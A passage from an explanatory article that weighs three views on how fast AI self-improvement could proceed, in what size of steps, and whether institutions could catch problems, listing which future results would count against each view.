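Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that current tests provide much evidence about self-improvement. Most of these tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents try to do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

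### What would count against each view

The three positions overlap. Progress could be fast and come in large steps while institutions delayed most of its effects. But some results would favour one over another:

- **Against Kapoor and colleagues:** Davidson could point to agents that produce research expert reviewers accept, followed by a clear rise in the speed of software progress. A new model that caused widespread harm within weeks, before most organizations had adopted it, would be stronger evidence still.
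- **Against Davidson:** Kapoor and colleagues could point to a company where AI did nearly all the research but software progress stayed below twice its old rate. That would suggest that experiments, computing power or human decisions were holding it back.
- **Against Ord:** Davidson could point to much faster progress that came in frequent releases, each no larger than before. The danger would then come from speed, with no increase in the size of the steps. Kapoor and colleagues could point to large jumps after which institutions still found and fixed problems before they spread.
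- **In Ord's favour:** A serious problem that went unnoticed in company tests of a much stronger model, but that users had easily found in a slightly stronger one, would show the value of the missing steps.

The evidence so far is inconclusive. Anthropic's figures in the spring implied a speed-up well below Davidson's doubling, though the company saw possible signs of acceleration by August. Mythos Preview could have tested whether institutions would limit the harm from a sudden jump in hacking ability, but its restricted release prevented a full test.
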